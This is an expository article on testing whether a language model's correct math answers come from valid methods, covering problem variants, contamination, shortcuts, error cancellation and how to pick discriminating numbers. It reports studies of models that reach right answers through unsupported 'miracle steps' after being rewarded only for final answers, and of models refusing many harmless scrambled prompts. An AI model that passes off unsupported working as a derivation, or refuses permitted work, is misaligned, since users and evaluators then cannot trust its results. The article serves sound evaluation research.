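# Varying a problem to test whether a language model's correct answer came from a valid method

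## What varying a problem can show about a right answer

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When given a mathematics problem, it writes out a solution and an answer. The answer can be right even if the method was invalid. The model may be repeating an answer from its training text, applying a rule of thumb that happens to fit, guessing, or making mistakes that cancel out. Testers try to distinguish these cases from a valid method by varying the problem. They change the numbers, wording or conditions, work out the right answer to the new version, and give that version to the same model.

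### Scoring by final answer

Such tests are needed because of how researchers score models. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers, and two mathematical ones come up often. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of which form the test set. The models of that year solved between 3.0 and 6.9 percent of them.

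Both benchmarks are scored on the final answer alone. For MATH, the model puts its answer inside a box command, and a program compares it with the reference answer after removing differences of format, such as 0.5 against 1/2. The program does not check the working above the box. This makes scoring easy and leaves little room for dispute, but it can also credit faulty solutions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to recognise correct solutions, labelled its training examples by final answer alone, and noted that some solutions would reach the right answer "using flawed reasoning, leading to false positives".

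*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls lines like those above the box a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final output. If Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, the chain is that two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. The obvious way to check the method is to read the chain. Wei and colleagues did this for 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time, and nearly all the chains were correct. (Their main text counts two answers that were right by coincidence, and their appendix counts one.) They attributed the low count to the format, since a free-form number is much harder to get right by luck than a multiple-choice question. Reading chains is slow, though, and a chain need not record the computation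 that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues left open how far it does.

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It happens because models learn from text scraped off the internet, where the benchmarks are also published. Developers commonly delete training documents that share too many runs of words with a benchmark (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues, 2024) lists what this filter misses: paraphrases, training data inherited from an earlier model whose sources nobody has documented, synthetic text from a contaminated model, and tuning that rewards a model until it settles on the known answers.

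One problem in the MATH benchmark asks for all solutions of $\sqrt{3x+6} = x+2$. The solutions are −2 and 1, but the benchmark's reference answer lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose output matched faulty reference answers like this one, and the matches disappeared when the researchers posed corrected versions with new values. This suggests recall but doesn't establish it, because a student who divides both sides by $\sqrt{x+2}$ also loses the root −2 and answers 1.

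### One square, three sources of the same answer

A model can answer one problem correctly by coincidence, even if its method is invalid. A valid method gives the right answer on every problem in its domain, so the tester varies the problem and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

An *instance* is a problem with all its numbers and names filled in. A *template* is a problem with variables in place of some numbers or names, together with rules for filling them in and a formula for the answer. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which Mark has $n_1$ trees and plants $n_2$ more, so he ends up with $n_1 + n_2$. Filling in 12 and 13 produces an instance whose answer is 25. A *variant* is a changed version of an original problem, either generated from a template or written by hand.

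A model asked for the area of a square of side 4 might correctly answer 16 without computing the area. The square's perimeter is also 16, and the model may remember the answer from a worksheet. Asking about a square of side 7 distinguishes these cases, because the area is 49, the perimeter is 28, and the remembered answer is still 16.

| Source of the answer | Side 4 | Side 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Area, $s^2$ | 16 | 49 |
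| Perimeter, $4s$ | 16 | 28 |
| Remembered answer | 16 | 16 |

Side 4 was a bad choice because the square's area and perimeter are both 16. At any other side length they differ, since $s^2 = 4s$ has no other positive solution, and neither equals the remembered 16. A wrong answer can then also indicate which method the model used. At side 7, an answer of 28 suggests that the model computed the perimeter, and 16 suggests that it recalled the answer from memory.

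Changing the side is only one thing a tester can do to this problem. Four kinds of change recur in the research:

- **Numbers.** The side becomes 7, and the same method gives a new answer.
- **Names.** The letter *k* replaces *s* for the side, and the mathematics and the answer stay as they were.
- **Setting.** An orchard with 7 rows of 7 trees replaces the square, and the plan of multiplying two equal numbers carries over.
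- **Conditions that defeat the method.** A rhombus with sides of 7 and an angle of 30 degrees replaces the square; squaring the side now gives 49, while the area is 24.5.

### Two limits of the logic

Passing the variants does not prove that the method is valid. Wei and colleagues give an example among their 50 chains. Of 36 penguins sunbathing, one-third go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. How many are left? The model calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting anything. The answer was right because the three groups are equal. The same faulty procedure gives the right answer for any total that divides by three, such as 60, so changing only the total would not reveal the fault. If the thirds become quarters, 18 of the 36 penguins remain, but the faulty procedure gives 9.

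Wei and colleagues classify this chain as "correct by chance". The model may instead have done the subtraction without writing it down, and the chain doesn't show which happened. The version with quarters could at least provide evidence against one of the two explanations.

The penguins example also limits a claim by Srivastava and colleagues, who argue that a model which solves several versions of a problem, say three, very likely reasons properly, because it is hard to be right that often by chance. This is a good argument that the model isn't guessing, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that gives the right answer for every instance the template can produce.

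Failing a variant does not prove that the original success was luck. A model may use the right formula for the area of a square and still get the multiplication wrong when the side is 4,827. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that a failure after changing the numbers could come from either the logic or the arithmetic. They therefore kept the numbers and scrambled the text of competition problems, for instance by reversing the word order, and told the model how to unscramble it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely coped, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. A refusal counts as a failure, but it is no evidence of how the model solves the problem when it does solve it.

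Changing the numbers in a problem can lower a model's accuracy even when the new numbers are small. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested three models with publicly available weights: DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B. Their software extracts the sequence of calculations from a word problem, substitutes other small values and recomputes the answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K problems, but mostly stayed near or above 98 percent on MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems. So at least these models were still sensitive to the particular numbers in 2026.

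The GSM8K losses are harder to interpret. Barker and colleagues cite earlier evidence that calculation slips account for much of this kind of fragility. They also built their variants from problems that a model had already answered correctly, so its score started at 100 percent and could not rise. A model that used a sound method but occasionally slipped would therefore show some drop.

### How the tests developed

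Early work tested systems much simpler than today's. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, examined programs that turned a short word problem into an equation. They first deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best program still produced the expected answer for 64.4 percent of one standard collection and 77.7 percent of another, so it did not need the question to produce those answers.

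Patel and colleagues also built a deliberately crude model that had no information about word order, and examined which words it relied on. When John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the model relied on the word "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8 to get 24. When the variant stated that John delivered 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, the model relied on "every" again and answered 72 instead of 8. They did not claim that every program worked this way, only that such a brittle one could score well.

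SVAMP is a set of 1,000 variants made from 100 seed problems. Some variants ask a different question about the same story, some change the information in it, and some reorder the story or add an irrelevant fact. The best program scored 43.8 percent on SVAMP, compared with more than 80 percent on the older collections.

SVAMP often changed several things at once. In a 2023 study, Stolfo and colleagues changed the numbers and the wording separately, and for each they distinguished changes that alter the true answer from changes that don't. If Mark's 12 and 13 trees become 10 and 15, the answer should stay at 25; if they become 10 and 20, it should change to 30. A model with a valid method changes its prediction only when the true answer changes. The researchers tested thirteen GPT-type models and later added models from the LLaMA family. When new numbers left the true answer unchanged, the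 strongest model, GPT-3 Davinci-003, still changed its prediction in 17 percent of cases for problems with two numbers and 87 percent for problems with three. The test considers only the predicted number, not any written working, so it may well understate what the same model could do step by step.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of changes by making eight variants of each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 10,552 in total. GPT-4 drafted the variants, and human annotators corrected almost a fifth of them. In one original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. One variant changes the numbers. Another gives her earnings and asks for the price of an egg. A third leaves out how many eggs the ducks lay, so the right response is to point out that this number is missing.

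GPT-4 fell from 93.25 percent on the originals to 85.58 percent on the variants, the smallest relative drop among 25 models. That average mixes quite different demands. Plain number swaps and rewording cost the models little, whereas extra steps, reversed questions, irrelevant facts and missing facts cost them more. Models also failed some originals and then solved variants of them, so a single failure was no more final than a single success. Li and colleagues did not check the solution chains and did not investigate why the models failed. (GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, drew its variants of GSM8K from templates.)

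GSM1k, built by Zhang and colleagues, consists of 1,205 new problems rather than variants of existing ones. Human annotators wrote them to match GSM8K in style, number of steps and size of answer. To compare difficulty, people were given 15 minutes on each set, and they solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The models in all four of these studies have long been superseded, and their scores are only of historical interest.

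Zhang and colleagues found that Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 percent but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a model can have some real ability even when familiarity has inflated its score. The size of the drop also did not closely match exposure to the test. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data and showed almost no drop. Another model had one of the largest drops, although it had probably not seen the test problems, since it assigned their text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems very similar to those in GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

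## Listing the ways a wrong method can reach the right answer

A tester can infer a cause from a wrong answer only after listing the possible causes. In the square example, the tester can connect an answer of 28 to the perimeter because someone thought of the perimeter beforehand. Six explanations cover most of the flawed solutions that researchers have described, and a single solution can involve two or three of them.

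### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is a *recalled answer*, which the model repeats from its training data regardless of the working it writes. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that began with a wrong equation. The model solved it, got $x = -827$, and on the next line gave the correct answer, $x = 73$. Nothing in the working leads to 73, so it is natural to suspect that the model recalled it.

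With a *recalled procedure*, the model does work through the problem, but it follows steps from similar problems without checking that they fit. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore speak second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved the variant in 10 of 20 trials. In three of the ten failures, it reduced the variant to the original problem and answered 1/12.

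A *shortcut* is a simple, invalid rule that gives the right answer on some instances. Mang and colleagues mention reducing 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which correctly gives 1/4. Striking out the shared digit also works on 19/95 but fails on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Other shortcuts depend on a word. For example, Patel and colleagues' crude model multiplied because the problem contained "every".

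A *guess* can succeed when there are few likely answers, even if the question is open-ended. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, illustrate this with a problem that asks for all functions satisfying $f(x^2 - y^2) = x f(x) - y f(y)$. The model tries some simple forms, finds that $f(x) = kx$ works, and gives that as the answer without ruling out any other function.

A *harmless error* is a mistake that the conclusion does not depend on. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the model finds −5 where it should find 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a physics solution in which the model wrongly described the phase of a wave passing through a slab, but the question was about the wave's amplitude. The steps that produced the answer may be sound in such cases, so it is debatable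 whether the method was wrong. This list includes harmless errors because some studies of flawed solutions count them.

### Errors that cancel

The remaining explanation is *error cancellation*, in which two or more mistakes offset each other. There are two kinds, and changing the problem's numbers affects them in opposite ways.

Suppose a problem requires 17 × 6 + 23 × 4. The model computes 17 × 6 as 112, which is ten too high, and 23 × 4 as 82, which is ten too low, so its sum, 194, is correct. This is numerical cancellation, because the errors offset each other only for particular numbers. If the problem has 23 × 5 instead of 23 × 4, and the model gets that product right but still computes 17 × 6 as 112, it answers 227 instead of 217.

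In structural cancellation, the form of the mistakes guarantees the offset. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ is $n(n+1)/2$. Suppose the model misremembers the formula as $m(m-1)/2$, where $m$ is how many numbers there are, and also counts one number too many, so that $m = n + 1$. Then

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} = \frac{(n+1)\,n}{2},$$

which is right for every $n$. For $n = 10$ the model computes 11 × 10 / 2 and gets 55, as it should. No other value of $n$ will reveal either mistake. To expose them, a variant has to remove one mistake and leave the other. If the problem states that there are ten numbers to add, the model has nothing to count, puts 10 into its formula and gets 45.

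Yeadon and colleagues report a real case in which a model's errors cancelled out. The model had to multiply two similar sums in a theoretical physics calculation, and it put the same unwanted factor into both. That factor is always 1 or −1, so the two copies multiplied to 1 and the final expression was correct.

The structure of a problem can also hide a single mistake. In one problem from Mang and colleagues' study, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. The point is at (−7, −1) after six rounds, and the model must find where it started. The model counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid six operations, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. It still gave the correct answer, (−7, −1). Two rounds of this process always return a point to its starting place, so undoing two rounds has the same effect as undoing six.

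Mang and colleagues call this success purely coincidental, but the faulty method would pass many tests. Changing the final point would not expose the mistake, and neither would using 9 or 12 rounds, because dividing a multiple of three by three never changes whether it is odd or even. Using four rounds would expose it, because the faulty count then leads to (−7, 3) while the right answer is still (−7, −1).

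The form of the requested answer can also hide a mistake. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that gave a probability of 9/20 when the correct value was 7/22. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. This is a coincidence, and changing the numbers in the problem would very probably remove it.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations across the four kinds of change, with a row for each kind of cancellation. "Survives" means the model should still answer correctly, and "old answer" means it should repeat the answer to the original problem. A new setting is assumed to bring new numbers, as the orchard did. A dagger marks the cells with some experimental evidence. The others are deduced from what the explanation means.

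| Explanation | New numbers | New names | New setting | Condition that defeats the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | Old answer † | Survives | Old answer, if the model still recognises the problem | Old answer † |
| Recalled procedure | Survives † | Survives | Survives, if the model still recognises the type of problem | Fails, with the result of the old method † |
| Shortcut | Survives only where the rule happens to agree | Survives, unless the rule depends on the name | Fails if the rule depends on the old wording | Usually fails † |
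| Guess | Right at the chance rate | Right at the chance rate | Right at the chance rate | Right at the chance rate |
| Numerical cancellation | Fails if the slips recur | Survives if the same slips recur | Fails if the slips recur | Fails if the slips recur |
| Structural cancellation | Survives | Survives | Survives if both mistakes carry over | Fails if the change removes one mistake |
| Harmless error | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails only if the new question depends on the error |

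A valid method also gives correct answers under the first three changes, so changing the numbers cannot distinguish it from a recalled procedure, a structural cancellation or a harmless error. The entries for numerical cancellation are conditional because a model may not repeat a slip. A model that got 17 × 6 wrong may get 18 × 6 right and then reach the variant's answer through correct working.

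The evidence suggests that models sometimes give recalled answers, but that recall is not the main cause of failure. Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote variants on which the usual method fails. They counted how often a model answered a variant with the original problem's answer. For 15 of the 18 models, these matches made up less than 10 percent of the errors. Only one pair of responses was also identical in wording.

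Even these matches may not come from recall. The round-table variant keeps the number of people at ten, so recalling the old answer and applying the old method both give 1/12. With twelve people, recall would still give 1/12, the old method would give 3/55, and the correct answer would be 1/55.

*MemoReason* (2026) gives more recent figures, for questions about documents. The researchers changed the numbers and dates in a document but kept the familiar names, which could still prompt a model to recall the original facts. They measured what share of a model's wrong answers repeated the original one. The highest rate for any model and type of question was 5 percent, but this is an average that counts a question with no wrong answers as zero, which lowers it. The questions also differ from published mathematics problems, because the changed document contains the information needed for the answer.

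Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed problems by making the original answer a given and one of the original numbers the unknown. Models sometimes still gave the original answer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation. This evidence is weak because the reversed problem includes the original answer, so the model could have copied it.

The evidence for recalled procedures is better. Huang and colleagues wrote a second set of variants that the original method still solves. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 94.3 percent on the original problems, 95.0 percent on this second set and 78.5 percent on the variants that defeat the original method. This fits the table, but the variants that defeat the method are also harder, so the drop alone doesn't show why the model failed. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation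 caused 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They counted any case where a model applied a learned technique to a problem it no longer suited as memorisation.

*MatheMagic* (2025) goes further by changing the rules of arithmetic and giving the model examples of the new rules. Models still gave the answer from ordinary arithmetic more often than expected by chance, though in the smallest model this may only reflect trouble with the answer format.

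For shortcuts, the dagger rests only on the crude model of Patel and colleagues, which doesn't show how often large models rely on one.

### How often flawed solutions reach the right answer

None of these studies measures how common all six causes are. Researchers have mostly counted flaws in written solutions, which is easier but only indirectly related to cause. Mang and colleagues did this for a small model, a version of Qwen3-4B they had trained by rewarding only correct final answers. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then looked for correct answers with flawed working and sorted the flaws into six types. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of their classification.

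| Type of flaw | Count | Example | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero; the solution is $x = 2$ | Recalled procedure |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | Shortcut or numerical cancellation |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every number | Shortcut |
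| Miracle steps | 21 | Confused working, then suddenly the correct $x = 1003$ | Recalled answer |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case required | Guess |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds −5 for 5 when only the absolute value matters | Harmless error |

Error cancellation has no separate row in the table. Mang and colleagues instructed their automatic judge to put mistakes that cancel under outcome irrelevance, together with harmless ones, so the counts don't show how common cancellation is. Their comparison of human and automatic marking does give an overall rate of flaws. Human annotators found a flaw in 152 of 403 right answers from this model, or 38 percent.

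Miracle steps are abrupt jumps to a correct result that the preceding working does not support. Mang and colleagues had the model answer each problem with no working and collected its top 64 candidate answers. The correct answer was among the candidates for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of the problems with other flaws. They concluded that the model could often reach the answer without the derivation, and that memory of the training data probably contributed. They describe the link as correlational.

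That caution seems right. Blind guessing cannot explain the result, because on AIME, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6 percent of the time. But for an AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidate answers also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than memory. If the comparison rests on the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point gap is only about four cases. Posing the same problems with new numbers would be a more direct test.

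In the main example, the problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two simple pairs, finds that they fail, and then gives the correct pair without deriving it. Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step, but it could equally be a third guess.

They also tested leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed solutions. Annotators found flawed solutions behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen because they invite flawed solutions, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Annotators sometimes had trouble judging o4-mini's solutions because they were so terse.

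Yeadon and colleagues found far fewer serious flaws. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no error, and 24 had a right answer and at least one error. In 8 of those 24, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later repaired. In 7 it was in a side claim, and in another 7 it was a calculation slip that didn't change the requested result. Only 2 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

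One of the two questions was partly about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reasoning was that the amplitude, a different quantity, falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. With only two possible directions, the model's correct answer is close to a lucky guess.

The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that all the values except zero come in identical pairs, and counted zero plus one pair. The two values in that pair are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count of three was right. A limit of 11.8 would have exposed the mistake, because the correct count would be two and counting zero plus pairs always gives an odd number.

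Mang and colleagues found flaws in 38 percent of right answers, while Yeadon and colleagues found errors of any kind in 16 percent and substantive failures in about 1 percent. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Mang and colleagues counted missing justification as a flaw, but Yeadon and colleagues accepted an unsupported claim if it was plausible. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions are largely failures of justification, and they account for 73 of the 131 flaws in the table. Yeadon and colleagues were stricter about false statements that the model later corrected, which they counted as errors and Mang and colleagues did not.

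The models and tasks were also different. Mang and colleagues studied a small model that had been rewarded for reaching the right answer by any route. When they also rewarded its working, the number of miracle steps flagged by an automatic judge fell from 175 to 50. The number of flagged errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and had more room for slips. These counts are approximate, since about a quarter of the judge's flags were wrong when the researchers checked them against human annotators. Yeadon and colleagues used far stronger models, left out multiple-choice and factual questions, and asked for numbered steps with one operation in each.

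The low figure rests on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The annotators also knew the correct answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

Right answers also come from flawed solutions more often when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions from twelve models, counting a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5 percent were flawed on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, and, on two collections of olympiad-level problems, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. Mang and colleagues' human labels show a similar rise, from 14 percent on MATH to 53 percent on OlympiadBench, for their two versions of the model combined.

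Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found more flawed solutions on harder problems, even though their annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. On AIME problems, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate of correct answers with flawed solutions than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

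Mahdavi and colleagues applied the strictest standard, requiring complete and rigorous solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The five models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, gave the right final answer to 31 to 63 percent of the problems that had one. Of the solutions that reached a right answer, one in eight of o1's and one in seven of o3-mini's were fully correct, and none of the other three models' were. On such problems, a model can easily find the right function or number but fail to prove that it is the only one.

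Models cannot yet reliably replace human annotators in checking the working. Yeadon and colleagues gave their solutions to eight models and asked them to find the first false step. Without the reference answer, the models flagged on average about half of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. Supplying the correct answer made them much better at spotting errors in solutions with wrong answers, but did not detectably improve their results on those 24. In a further experiment, the researchers gave seven of the models solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as correct. The share of these solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the working had not changed.

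## Choosing numbers that make wrong methods fail

New numbers expose a wrong method only if the method gives a wrong answer for them. Suppose $x$ stands for the numbers in a problem, $f(x)$ is the answer from a valid method and $g(x)$ is the answer from a wrong method that the tester suspects. The *coincidence set* contains every choice of numbers for which the two agree:

$$C = \{x : f(x) = g(x)\}.$$

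A *discriminating instance* has numbers outside this set. For the square, $f = s^2$ and $g = 4s$, so the set contains only $s = 4$.

In the penguin problem, the faulty procedure gives the correct answer for infinitely many choices of numbers. If $1/k$ of $N$ penguins go swimming and another $1/k$ go to eat, then $N - 2N/k$ remain, while the faulty procedure gives $N/k$. The two are equal when $k = 3$, whatever the value of $N$, so the tester has to change $k$ to expose the faulty procedure.

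### How often random numbers coincide

The answers to many problems are polynomials, sums of terms such as $3xy^2$. The degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, here 3, and the degree of a polynomial is the highest degree among its terms. Suppose the correct method gives $f$ and a wrong method gives $g$, where $f$ and $g$ are different polynomials of degree at most $d$ in one variable. They agree on at most $d$ values, because $f - g$ is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most $d$ and so has at most $d$ roots. If $d = 2$, the wrong method must give a wrong answer for at least one of any three different values. The same holds for a remembered answer, since a constant is a polynomial of degree 0.

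With several variables, the coincidence set can be infinite. Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Lecture 9*, gives the example of $x^2 - y$, which is zero all along a curve. A tester who wanted certainty could need as many as $(d+1)^n$ points for $n$ variables, but random numbers give near-certainty much more cheaply. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma applies when the tester draws each variable independently from a finite set $S$, with every value equally likely. The chance of landing in the coincidence set is then

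$$P[f(x) = g(x)] \le \frac{d}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of values in $S$.

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle, $ab$, and a model gives the perimeter, $2a + 2b$. Each side is a whole number from 1 to 20, so $d = 2$, $|S| = 20$ and the bound is 10 percent. The difference between the two formulas is

$$ab - 2a - 2b = (a-2)\,b - 2a.$$

The factor $a - 2$ is zero for one of the twenty values of $a$. For each of the others, at most one value of $b$ makes the whole expression zero. The chance of a coincidence is therefore at most 1/20 + 1/20, or 10 percent. The general proof repeats this step, one variable at a time. The true rate here is 0.75 percent, because only three of the 400 possible rectangles (3 by 6, 4 by 4 and 6 by 3) have equal area and perimeter.

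A model that always used one particular wrong formula would pass three independent draws with probability at most $(2/20)^3$, or 0.1 percent. If the tester suspects thirty wrong formulas, the chance that at least one of them passes all three draws could be as high as 3 percent. The probability that a passing model used a wrong method is different, because it also depends on how common wrong methods are.

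Testing programs was one of the lemma's original uses. In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and DeMillo published a version for software engineers in 1978. Their bound, $dn/|S|$, was weaker, but it was enough to show that a few random tests could replace $(d+1)^n$ fixed ones.

*AdaR* (2025), which describes a way to train models on problems with varied numbers, similarly argues that shortcuts in general do no better than guessing once the numbers in a template are random, because superficial features of those numbers no longer predict the correct reasoning. This holds only if the template breaks the link between the shortcut and the answer.

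### When the bound does not apply

Most templates have rules that keep the story realistic or the answer tidy, so the draws are no longer independent and uniform. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, redraws its parameters until the situation is physically possible. If a template's rules reject nine draws in ten, the bound grows tenfold, because every coincidence may be among the draws that remain. For the rectangle, the bound would rise from 10 percent to an uninformative 100 percent.

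Divisibility rules can also hide a model's failure to round up. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a template from GSM-Symbolic in which a cook peels and sautés a number of shrimps. The total must be divisible by both the number she peels per minute and the number she sautés at a time. These rules leave 131 of the 1,260 possible combinations of the three numbers, and the number of batches is whole in all of them. The template therefore never produces a case such as 80 shrimps sautéed 30 at a time, where she would need three batches and a model that allowed time for only 2.67 would be wrong.

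The bound also fails for a shortcut that uses different formulas for different numbers. Suppose the right answer is $a - b$, but a model always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For whole numbers from 1 to 20, the model is right in 210 of the 400 cases, or 52.5 percent, whereas the bound for two different polynomials of degree 1 would be 5 percent. Three random draws would miss this fault about 14 percent of the time. Many word problems require $a$ to be larger than $b$ so that the answer isn't negative, and the shortcut is always right on those problems.

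The valid method may also have several cases. In *EngTrace*, changing the parameters can move a problem into a different physical regime, with a different governing equation. Unless the parameter ranges include values from every regime, a model that uses only some of the equations can answer every instance correctly.

### Published templates that a wrong method can pass

For each of the following templates, at least one wrong method gives the correct answer on every instance. The wrong methods come from working through the published formulas, not from the papers' own analysis, so they show which errors a template can fail to detect but aren't evidence that any model has made those errors.

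*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turns problems from American mathematics competitions into templates. In one problem, Alicia and Beth start at the same time from cities 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The task is to find how far from Alicia's city they meet, and the answer is 27 miles. In the template, Alicia's speed $X$ ranges from 10 to 20, and Beth's speed $Y$ is always $30 - X$.

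The two cyclists therefore always approach each other at 30 miles per hour and meet after an hour and a half. A model might remember the 1.5 hours from a published solution and multiply it by Alicia's speed. The answer would be right every time, even though the model never used Beth's speed or the distance. The correct formula is $45X/(X+Y)$, which equals $1.5X$ exactly when $X + Y = 30$, so every instance of the template is in the coincidence set. If the speeds were independent whole numbers from 1 to 20, only 11 of the 400 pairs would add up to 30.

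| Method | 18 and 12 mph | 10 and 20 mph | 20 and 5 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, $45X/(X+Y)$ | 27 | 15 | 36 |
| 1.5 × Alicia's speed | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Ratio of the speeds × Alicia's speed | 27 | 5 | 80 |

The last row shows another coincidence in the original problem, since 18/12 is also 1.5. The template does expose this wrong method, as the middle column shows. Speeds of 20 and 5 expose both wrong methods and still give a whole-number answer.

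Another problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The template picks one slope $m$ from 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5 and sets the other to $(1+m)/(1-m)$, which gives 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The angle is 45 degrees for all three pairs, so a model that has memorized the answer or guesses a familiar angle passes every variant.

The answer stays constant because, when both slopes are fractions or whole numbers, 45 is the only acute angle that is a whole number of degrees. The tester can avoid this by asking for the tangent of the angle, which is 1 for the original pair and 4/3 for slopes of 3 and 1/3. Slopes of $\sqrt{3}$ and $1/\sqrt{3}$ would also work, since the angle is then 30 degrees.

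Constant answers are a recognised option in *VAR-MATH*, and three of the eleven example templates in its appendix have one. In one of the three, the problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab.$$

There is exactly one such pair, because the left side is never smaller than $32ab$ and equals it only when $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. The template changes the coefficients but adjusts the right side to preserve this property, so the answer is always 1. Replacing 32 with 31 in the original equation would make the answer 0.

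**The letters of SIXTEEN.** Srivastava and colleagues rewrote a MATH problem that asks for the probability that the two E's are not adjacent when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. Their code generates words of 6 to 16 letters, always with exactly two E's. For a word of $n$ letters, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of positions for the E's, and $n-1$ of those pairs are adjacent. The chance that the E's are adjacent is therefore $2/n$, and the answer is

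$$1 - \frac{2}{n} = \frac{n-2}{n}.$$

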